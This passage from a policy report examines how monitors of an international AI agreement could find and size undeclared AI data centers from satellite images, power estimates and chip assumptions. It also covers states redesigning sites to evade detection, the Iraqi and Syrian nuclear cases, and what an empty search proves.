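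The American method also uses documents, and this part may not carry over to other countries. US data centers normally need air-quality permits because their diesel generators pollute, and these permits list the number and size of the generators. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Permit rules vary by country, and the documents may not be public.

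Aerial photography is also easier in the United States. In Memphis, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, although the company had been offered permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A treaty monitor usually can't fly a plane over another country's territory.

### Nearly identical buildings at Horinger

After identifying a building as a data center, a monitor must still determine whether the computers inside run AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, faced this problem at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus's three zones, West, South and North, have nearly identical three-story buildings.

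The cooling equipment differed between zones, however. Buildings in the West and South zones had many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They also checked that the equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that more was still to be installed on the North buildings.

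The comparison is fairly convincing because the buildings share an owner, a climate and a basic design. A comparison of buildings from different companies would be much weaker. An analyst who ruled out every building with little visible cooling would also rule out Amazon's standard design.

Dense cooling doesn't prove that a building runs AI, because cryptocurrency mining can also need a lot of power in a small space. Cottier and Bye had Huawei documents for Horinger that described servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models. A monitor studying an undeclared site would probably have no such documents.

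The analysts also used the satellite images to judge which buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had colored fringes, which indicates that the blades were turning, since many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment. Based on these signs, the finished exteriors and the parked cars, the analysts counted three of the four densely cooled buildings as operating and expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

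For Bayin Ulanqab, Epoch AI instead assumed that each building started operating three months after its structure was complete. So the two sets of opening dates are based on different kinds of evidence, even though both began with satellite images.

### From cooling equipment to megawatts

The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity drawn by the computing equipment without cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI built a model of cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Its inputs are the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor area of each unit. The model then uses this formula:

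IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a number above 1 that accounts for the extra heat the cooling system has to remove from power supplies, lighting and other equipment.

According to the product specifications, true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Errors have been smaller in practice. In two cases where the analysts knew the actual cooling capacity, the model's estimates were almost exact. Where they had another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it.

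But the analysts had adjusted the model using those same reference figures. The largest error was higher before the adjustment, so the range of 77 to 118 percent may be too narrow for new sites. The reference sites were also probably mostly American, like the database. Separately, Epoch AI found that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimate for a foreign site with unfamiliar equipment could still be off by more than that.

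Cottier and Bye used the model to estimate 286 MW of IT power for the four densely cooled buildings at Horinger. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports similar estimates of 304 MW based on the substation and 230 MW based on the backup generators. This agreement makes an error as large as the one at Fairwater less likely. But all three figures measure the power the buildings could handle, which can be more than their computers use.

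Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore uses a lower power figure for the computers. According to public reports, about 76 percent of racks across the surrounding development area were in use, which reduces the estimate from 286 MW to about 216 MW. Excluding the fourth building, which had not yet opened, leaves 170 MW in operation. A monitor without the occupancy figure might have used the full 286 MW, about a third too high for the four buildings and two-thirds too high for the three in operation.

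### Inferring the type of chip

Analysts compare sites with different chips by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing performance of a single Nvidia H100, measured as the maximum number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second. According to Cottier and Bye, Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

The chips are inside the building, so analysts usually have to infer their type. Epoch AI identifies the probable owner, then uses sales and ownership records to estimate which chips that owner had when the building opened. It normally assumes a chip goes into use about one quarter after its sale. For example, it assumes B200s for a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025.

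Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated chip sales and a four-month delay to estimate that Horinger's three operating buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. This comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They checked the result against the estimated 907,000 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. Horinger would need only about a tenth of these, so the estimate is plausible, but the check doesn't confirm which chips the buildings hold.

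At other Chinese sites, the owner or chip supplier is less certain. Epoch AI assumes the Bayin Ulanqab site uses 910C chips but labels its identification of ByteDance as the owner speculative. Tom's Hardware covered a Bloomberg report about a 1 GW data center run by the Chinese company Z.ai and filled only with Chinese chips. Bloomberg's source didn't name the supplier, and Tom's Hardware suggested Huawei because of the models Z.ai had trained before.

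The type of chip can't be inferred from a building's location in China either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that legal purchases from foreign companies gave China more than 460,000 H100-equivalents. These included about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips, which were sold until April 2025 and are each equivalent to only 0.15 H100s. The first building at Bayin Ulanqab opened in July 2025, so it could hold H20s, given the usual delay of one quarter. If each H20 drew 400 W and had the same overheads as newer servers, the building's 38 MW would support about 8,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 21,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 910Cs.

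Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents can also be misleading. ChinaTalk points out that the unit is better suited to measuring capacity for training models than for running them, and that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at the latter. A limit expressed in H100-equivalents would therefore understate how well a building full of H20s could run models for users.

### Capacity per 100 megawatts

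The analysts estimate the number of chips with this formula:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × overhead)

The overhead covers processors, memory, networking and other computing equipment that supports the AI chips. Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for many servers, based on a recent Nvidia system. If a B200 draws 1,000 W, then 100 MW supports:

100,000,000 W / (1,000 W × 1.74) ≈ 57,000 chips

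At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, this comes to about 144,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip drew 1,200 W, the total would be about 120,000, so the estimate depends on the chip's power rating as well as its model.

Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 48,000 per 100 MW, which is a third of the B200 figure. The table compares this with other sites, using estimates from Epoch AI and its directory, including *Google Omaha*.

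| Site | Main type of chip | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 118,000 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 84,000 |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 79,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Huawei Ascend | 221 MW | 123,000 | 56,000 |
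| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 48,000 |

New Carlisle uses more power than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less computing capacity. Horinger uses 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2 but has 7 percent of its computing capacity. The analysts calculated many of the capacities using assumptions about the chips, so these ratios aren't independent measurements of chip performance.

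The right assumption about computing capacity per megawatt also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. If both trends are accurate, capacity per megawatt at the record sites doubles about every two years. A monitor using chip data from two years earlier could underestimate a leading new site's computing capacity by half.

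This trend may not apply in China. Epoch AI projects that a sixth building at Horinger, expected to open in 2028 with newer Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, would add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, or about 27,000 per 100 MW, which is less than the current buildings provide. In a separate analysis of chip production, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing performance per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times in 2026 to nine times in 2028. This measure differs from performance per watt, but both suggest that confusing the two companies' chips could become a more serious mistake.

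### False accusations and missed breaches

Suppose an agreement required states to declare every site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a monitor found an undeclared building with 100 MW of IT power. A wrong assumption about the chips inside could reverse the monitor's conclusion about whether the site should have been declared.

| Chips in the building | Chips the monitor assumes | True capacity | Estimated capacity | Result |
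|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend, as at Horinger | B200 | 48,000 | 144,000 | False accusation |
| B200 | Ascend, as at Horinger | 144,000 | 48,000 | Missed breach |

In both rows, the monitor has found the building, recognized it as an AI data center and measured its power correctly, and its only error is the assumption about the chips.

The limit corresponds to about 70 MW of B200s or 210 MW of Horinger's chips. At any power between those figures, including Horinger's 170 MW, the type of chip alone could determine whether the state had broken the agreement. If Horinger's operating buildings held B200s, their capacity would be about 244,000 H100-equivalents, well above Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval. That interval is useful only if Cottier and Bye are broadly right about which chips Huawei uses on its own campus. An interval for an undeclared building with an unknown owner would have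 to be much wider.

Even with the right chips, the interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, which includes the limit of 100,000. The best estimate would be below the limit, but not with 90 percent confidence.

Negotiators could avoid this problem by limiting IT power directly, since it is easier to estimate from outside. But under a limit of 100 MW, a state with B200s could have three times as much computing capacity at each site as a state with Horinger's chips. A limit on computing capacity would be fairer, but checking it would require sales records, inspections or some other evidence of which chips are inside.

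## Deliberate redesign: when the monitored state knows what is looked for

In the cases so far, foreign sites differed from the training data for reasons unrelated to the detector. A state that wants to hide a facility can also deliberately redesign it so that it no longer shows the signatures, or observable features, that a monitor looks for.

### A change made in response to the detector

In the earlier invented example of ordinary shift, recall fell from 85.5 to 49 percent because sites without visible cooling were more common abroad. A state that knows the detector usually misses such sites can build only that type, which lowers recall to 20 percent:

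Ordinary shift: recall = sum over all types of (share of sites × recall on that type)

Deliberate redesign: recall = lowest recall on any type the state can afford to build

A monitor needs to know how accurate the detector is on the type of facility it detects worst, which average accuracy on past sites doesn't reveal. If the state invents a type that appears nowhere in the training data, the detector may do even worse.

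Retraining the detector on a newly discovered site also helps less, because a state hiding its sites can redesign the next one as soon as it learns of the discovery. It can't easily change finished buildings, though, so the retrained detector may still find those.

### Designs that lose a signature for ordinary reasons

Some designs remove a signature unintentionally. Some of Amazon's data centers have no visible fans, for example, and a builder in a cold climate may need less cooling equipment than one in a desert. The builder's reasons matter once the monitor has found such a building and must decide whether to accuse the state of concealment and whether to expect the next site to look the same.

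To judge whether a redesign is meant to conceal, a monitor can check whether the owner uses the same design where it has nothing to hide. Amazon passes this test because it has put up similar buildings at well-known sites in Indiana and Mississippi. The monitor can also ask whether the change saves money or improves performance, because a costly addition with no engineering purpose is hard to explain innocently. A change is also suspicious if it comes soon after an agreement takes effect or soon after the features monitors look for become public. But a state can choose a design that is both cheaper and harder to recognize, and then truthfully give cost as its reason.

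### The argument that redesign defeats detection

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. The detector relies on features that a builder can change.
2. The state knows those features or can guess them.
3. Changing them costs the state less than concealment is worth to it.
4. No other evidence reveals the site.

If all four are true, the state can build an undeclared site that the monitor won't find.

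Physics limits how much a builder can change, because the site has to release its heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers this requires are hard to hide. But cooling equipment can take several forms, and the amount of heat stands out only at a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and considers this too little to reveal a secret site. Amazon's New Carlisle data center uses more than 170 times as much power. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for small sites than for the largest ones.

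The monitor could undermine the second premise by keeping its detector secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some verification methods so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others confidential as a further deterrent. However, secrecy protects the details of a detector better than the general idea behind it. Epoch AI publishes the features its analysts look for, and a data-center engineer could guess most of them anyway. A monitor may also have to reveal some of its methods to prove an accusation. Secrecy still helps, because a state can't be sure a redesign has worked unless it can run the monitor's detector on its own building.

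Redesign can also take money and time and reduce performance. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that money, suitable sites and chips are so scarce that anyone is unlikely to build large data centers in secret. But a government may accept costs that a company would not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a state that trains a model across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, instead of one site with 100,000. It judges that even if this made training 30 percent more expensive, a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

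Delay could be a bigger deterrent than money. The computing capacity of the largest known site has doubled about every seven months, so a project that finished seven months late could face a rival with twice its capacity. Delay matters less to a state that only wants to reach a fixed level of AI capability, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power required. One estimate puts this improvement at threefold a year, and at that rate a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Delay would also matter less if the agreement were slowing everyone else down.

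The fourth premise leaves out everyone who builds, supplies or works at the site. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably omit construction workers and suppliers. Any of these people could reveal a violation. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, vetted group, and AI may reduce the number of staff needed.

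The third and fourth premises are connected, because good evidence from other sources makes redesign less worthwhile. Let r₁ and r₂ be the detector's recall before and after the redesign, q the chance that other evidence reveals the site, and L the cost to the state of being caught. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the site escapes only when both fail, so the redesign is worth:

(r₁ − r₂) × (1 − q) × L

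Suppose that being caught would cost the state $20 billion, and that a $3 billion redesign lowers recall from 85.5 to 20 percent. With no other evidence, the redesign is worth $13.1 billion, more than it costs. If other evidence would reveal the site 90 percent of the time, the redesign is worth $1.3 billion, less than it costs. These figures are invented, and a redesign might also raise the chance that other evidence reveals the site, since it can require more contractors who know about the project.

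### Iraq's uranium enrichment before 1991

Two nuclear cases offer a test of the argument, although analysts in both relied on their own judgment and not on machine-learning detectors.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret program to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope a bomb needs. Its main method was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses large magnets. The United States had used EMIS to make material for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned it.

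In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq, called overlooking EMIS a major intelligence error. They blamed national agencies, independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors had even been visiting reactors at Tuwaitha, the research site where Iraqi scientists were developing EMIS in other buildings, but their job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared.

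According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had assumed that they would notice such a large, power-hungry project early and that no country would choose an obsolete method. The 175 MW substation at the main plant in Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was physical evidence of such a project. During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, but they did not consider EMIS.

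This was mainly a blind spot. Iraq had good practical reasons to choose EMIS, including cheap electricity and declassified American wartime research. An Iraqi evaluation finished in 1981 had judged it the most appropriate method, according to the Arms Control Association. But the wish to avoid detection also played a part. Iraqi officials told inspectors they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies might attract attention. Iraq also concealed the purpose of some foreign orders for EMIS parts.

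In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), the physicist Gsponer claims to have concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). He didn't write a report on this until 1995, after the program had become public, so the claim is hard to assess. If the claim is true, the clues were available to someone who took the method seriously.

The program came to light through a war, a defector and unusually intrusive inspections. During the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment from the building, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to enter any facility in Iraq. While the first team was there in May 1991, a man fled the country and described a huge EMIS project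 on which he said he was an electrical engineer.

Inspectors still needed proof. Surveillance showed Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that might have been parts of the magnets. On June 28, inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound west of Baghdad. Guards kept them out, but the inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Iraq declared its enrichment programs soon afterwards. Air raids had destroyed the Tarmiya plant during the war. Before that, according to Davis and Kay's article, Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

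### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

Syria disguised its reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates River. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials said they believed construction had begun in 2001 with North Korean help. The unfinished building resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which analysts knew well, until Syria added thin outer walls and a light roof that changed its outline.

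The finished building had none of the outward signs the officials associated with a reactor, such as a massive electrical system, ventilation or cooling. Not all of these absences show an intent to deceive. The officials concluded that the reactor was not meant to generate electricity, so it did not need power lines. The extra walls and roof are better evidence of disguise, because they altered the building's shape after the main hall was complete.

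The reactor still needed cooling. The officials pointed to a pump house and pipes that would have brought water from the Euphrates. But a pipeline can serve many kinds of facility, so they also had to rule out an oil-fired power plant, irrigation and water treatment.

Satellite images contributed fairly late to the discovery. From 2001, American agencies had information about cooperation between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear organizations, and in 2005 they received indications of a joint project in eastern Syria. Analysts then searched images of that region and found a large building they couldn't identify. In the only good older image, the building already looked complete from outside.

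The answer came in the spring of 2007 with dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building. Analysts matched the doors, windows and holes in the walls to the satellite images to confirm that the photographs showed the same place. The officials wouldn't disclose who had taken them. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) begins the Israeli side of the story in December 2003, when the discovery of Libya's nuclear program surprised Israeli intelligence. Israel reportedly then reviewed its intelligence on the rest of the region.

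Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007, when the officials thought it was weeks or months from operating. President Bashar al-Assad denied that it was a reactor. In an interview reported by The Washington Times (2008), he asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site in the open desert without anti-aircraft guns. The argument was weak because, according to Davis and Kay, Tarmiya had no visible air defenses either.

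Even with the photographs, the officials had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program, though they had high confidence that it was a reactor. They could think of no other use for it, but they hadn't found the other parts of such a program, including a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. A monitor that finds an undeclared data center could similarly have good evidence of what the building is but not of which models the state is training there.

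Contrary to the fourth premise, other evidence eventually revealed both sites, but it took about six years in Syria and about nine in Iraq. Neither country's program had produced a bomb by then. A state training an AI model might need only months, so similar evidence could arrive too late. The two cases may also make monitoring look more effective than it is, because historians can only study the secret facilities that someone found.

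### What verification researchers expect of hidden data centers

Researchers who study AI agreements generally expect satellites to find large data centers, but not smaller ones that a state is determined to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that a state's own remote monitoring can detect large AI infrastructure but has limited power against concerted attempts at concealment. It considers on-site inspections more reliable, although the inspected state has to agree to them.

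*Verifying International Agreements on AI* classifies satellite images as a supplementary method, because a state could get around them even if the monitor used them well. It presents evidence from people and chips as more promising. Hiding a building from satellites would probably cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it. A monitor could also track random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, to check that nobody was secretly assembling large numbers of them.

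The report finds that states could eventually become confident in this kind of verification, but that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or needs more testing. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. RAND, an American research organization, released it without formal peer review.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic about finding buildings. It says a state could probably hide each of many 5,000-chip clusters if it already had the chips. It recommends monitoring both data centers and chips but relying more on the chips, since fewer than 20 factories worldwide are essential to making them. This would also spare monitors from inspecting many irrelevant buildings; when the report appeared, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity used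 by data centers.

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect facilities only down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known facilities and finding hidden capacity. It predicts that finding hidden capacity will become unworkable first if better AI training methods allow smaller facilities to break an agreement. The 10 MW figure is an expert judgment, not a measurement of recall, and a detector could miss even a larger site if its training data contained no examples of that design.

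Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the chips, though this figure seems to predate its estimate that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It searched only for large facilities, so the chips it didn't locate aren't necessarily hidden.

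Chip tracking can also have blind spots, because someone has to decide which chips to track. Export controls had a similar gap before 1991, when they did not cover the materials and equipment Iraq needed for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), and suppliers could sell them to any research laboratory. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer graphics chips from its analysis, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these chips could cause major problems if someone learned to combine large numbers of them for training. It adds that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to collect that many.

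## What a search that finds nothing can show

Suppose a monitor runs its detector over a whole country and finds no undeclared data center. Either the country has none or the detector missed one. How confidently the monitor can rule out a miss depends on the detector's recall in that country, but the monitor has usually measured recall only in its own country.

### From recall to the chance of a hidden site

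Let p be the probability, before the search, that the country has an undeclared site, and let r be the detector's recall there. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the country has at most one undeclared site and that human reviewers remove every false alarm. The search then always comes back empty if there is no site, and comes back empty with probability 1 − r if there is one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives:

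P(site | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If the prior (the probability before the search that the country has a site) is 20 percent, the country has a site in 200 of every 1,000 such searches. A detector with 90 percent recall misses 20 of the 200, so 820 searches find nothing, and the country has a site in 2.4 percent of those. A detector with 30 percent recall misses 140, so 940 searches find nothing, and the country has a site in 14.9 percent of those.

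An analyst who measured 90 percent recall at home and assumes the same abroad will report a 2.4 percent chance of a hidden site. If recall abroad is really 30 percent, the correct figure is six times as high. The list of candidates is empty in both cases, so the search gives the analyst no reason to doubt the estimate.

In the BELDE land-cover tests, one model's average recall fell from 83.6 percent in Europe to 57.9 percent in Korea, a smaller drop than one from 90 to 30 percent. If a site detector had those recall figures, the chance of a hidden site after a search that found nothing would be 3.9 percent with the European figure and 9.5 percent with the Korean one.

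The result also depends on the prior:

| Probability before the search | After, with 90% recall | After, with 60% recall | After, with 30% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 28.6% | 41.2% |

Two governments can therefore agree on the images and the detector's recall but still disagree about whether a state is complying. Statistics also can't determine how low the probability has to be. According to War on the Rocks, the number each side proposed in the 1963 nuclear test ban talks was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification.

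An analyst who doesn't know the recall abroad can use an average. If recall is equally likely to be 90 or 30 percent, the average is 60 percent, and an empty search lowers a prior of 20 percent to 9.1 percent. The empty search is also slight evidence that recall is low, because a poor detector finds nothing more often. Here it raises the probability that recall is only 30 percent from 50 to 53 percent.

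### The beacons of Air France Flight 447

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how this kind of uncertainty can matter in practice. The plane disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people aboard. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the search in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. The wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position, and both flight recorders carried beacons designed to emit sound underwater. Two ships searched for these signals for 31 days, mainly along the intended flight path, and detected none.

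In August, searchers used sonar to the south, in an area the ships had not covered. In 2010 they searched a rectangle to the north and west. Oceanographers had calculated the rectangle from drifting bodies and debris and called it a 95 percent confidence zone. Neither search found the wreck. French investigators then asked Stone and colleagues for a new probability map based on all the evidence, including the failed searches. In April 2011, searchers guided by the map found the wreck within a week, near the center of the original circle.

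*Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains that the ships would very likely have heard working beacons. After hearing nothing, searchers should have considered both that the ships had missed working beacons and that the beacons were not working. The ships' recall was high for working beacons and zero for silent ones. Similarly, a detector's recall can be high for familiar designs and close to zero for a design missing from its training data.

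Stone and colleagues divided the probability among 75,000 possible locations. After each failed search, they multiplied the probability of each location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results so that they added up to 1. A monitor can do the same with types of building. The table applies this method to the three types of site abroad in the earlier invented example.

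| Type of site (invented) | Share before the search | Chance of a miss | Share after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop cooling | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Ground-level chillers | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| No visible cooling | 60% | 80% | 94% |

If the country has a hidden site, that site almost certainly has no visible cooling. The monitor should therefore examine buildings without visible cooling next, rather than run the same detector again.

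### Testing on the sites a monitor already knows

The monitor could test its detector on confirmed sites in the target country instead of relying on the detection rate measured at home, but there are usually few such sites. Of the 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, 36 are in five American states.

The sites a monitor knows about are also likely to be the easiest to find. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in the news and other public sources it relies on. Larger sites are more likely to attract reports. Analysts also find some sites because they are already looking nearby. Epoch AI's analysts came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park. A test on sites collected this way would mostly measure recall on large, publicized data centers in expected places.

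Suppose a country has 20 sites, of which 12 are conspicuous and eight are not. The detector has 90 percent recall on the conspicuous sites and 20 percent on the other eight, so it finds 62 percent overall. If the monitor knows of ten sites, all conspicuous, the detector will probably find about nine of them, and the monitor will estimate the detector's recall at 90 percent. The test would be even more misleading if the monitor had found those ten sites with the same detector, because the detector would then find all ten again.

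Sites that the state has declared under an agreement have a similar problem. Their labels are reliable, but the state has no reason to disguise these sites, and it could declare its conspicuous buildings while hiding those of another design.

### Ten test sites and no misses

Even a representative set of test sites gives only a rough estimate if it is small. Suppose the detector finds all ten sites in a random sample. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)¹⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5 percent of the time is:

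m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

At 95 percent confidence, then, the detector could still be missing about one site in four. The same calculation gave a possible recall as low as 61 percent after six correctly identified North Korean tests.

Doctors face this problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, recommends a shortcut that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. For ten cases this gives 30 percent, slightly above the exact figure of 26 percent, and the shortcut becomes more accurate as n grows. A monitor using the exact formula would need 29 test sites without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 10 percent, and 59 to show that it is below 5 percent. A single miss in ten sites raises the upper limit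 from 26 to 39 percent.

More test sites help only if they are representative of the facilities being sought. Testing the detector on a hundred conspicuous data centers would put a tight limit on how often it misses conspicuous ones, but would give almost no information about how often it misses less conspicuous ones.

The upper limit is not a best estimate, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as one to be conservative may backfire when the number is used in a later decision. They prefer to start from what is already known about the rate and update that with the test results. Starting from supposed ignorance is not fully neutral, because ignorance can be represented in several ways, which can lead to conflicting recommendations. If every miss rate is equally likely beforehand, the expected miss rate after ten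 finds out of ten is 8.3 percent. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, leads to 4.5 percent.

A monitor usually knows something about how detectors perform in new countries. Suppose its experience suggests a miss rate of around 30 percent, and it gives this as much weight as a test in which the detector missed three of ten sites. If the detector then finds all ten sites in a new test, the combined record is three misses in 20, or 15 percent. If the chance of a hidden site was 20 percent before the search, finding nothing would lower it to 3.6 percent. Using the upper limit of 26 percent for the miss rate would give 6.1 percent, and treating the perfect test score as perfect recall would give zero.

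### Detectors that miss the same sites

A monitor might try to reduce misses by running two detectors and checking anything that either one flags. If each misses 30 percent of sites and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. If they learned from the same examples, they may miss exactly the same sites. The pair would then miss 30 percent, no better than either detector alone. The general formula for this case is:

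Joint miss rate = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 19.5 percent. If the prior probability of a hidden site is 20 percent, an empty result from both detectors lowers it to 2.2 percent when their misses are independent and to 7.0 percent when they miss the same sites.

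*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measured error correlations among models trained on the same data. On a set of small photographs, two convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, made strongly correlated errors. Their errors correlated only weakly with those of simpler kinds of model. Another test used eight models that predicted house prices, each with a different input left out. Their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, so giving two detectors slightly different inputs may not make them very independent. Shared features are a likely explanation for such results. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that networks that had learned more of the same features also made more of the same mistakes.

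Neither experiment involved searching for facilities. Li and colleagues used small samples and did not try to make their models accurate. In their image test, the training and test photographs came from the same collection. Errors could be more correlated in a new country, where both detectors are applied to the same unfamiliar designs.

Buying the detectors from different companies may not solve the problem. The evidence for this comes from language models, which are only loosely comparable to detectors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But some correlation was unavoidable, because an outcome nobody could have predicted produces errors in the same direction for all three models.

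*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, but also if they were more accurate. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this is also true of detectors, a monitor who chooses the two most accurate ones could end up with a pair that has similar blind spots.

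A human analyst can share these blind spots too. An analyst who learned to recognize data centers from the same confirmed sites will probably look for the same fans and generators as the detector. Suppose the analyst searches the country separately and has the same recall as the detector on each type of building in the table above. The detector's overall miss rate abroad is 51 percent, so if the errors were fully independent, both would miss 26 percent of sites. But both do badly on buildings without visible cooling. Even if their errors are independent within each type, they jointly miss 39 percent:

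0.20 × 0.05² + 0.20 × 0.10² + 0.60 × 0.80² ≈ 39%

An analyst who reviews only the detector's candidates can't find the facilities it missed. Adding observers doesn't necessarily help if they share an assumption, as the failure to recognize Iraq's main enrichment method showed.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

A monitor can avoid some of these problems by comparing the sites it has found with an independent estimate of what all the sites contain. Epoch AI does this for the whole world by dividing the total computing capacity of the AI data centers it has located by the estimated capacity of all the AI chips sold. On November 6, 2026, it put the result at 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent, which implies that between 22 and 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites missing from its database.

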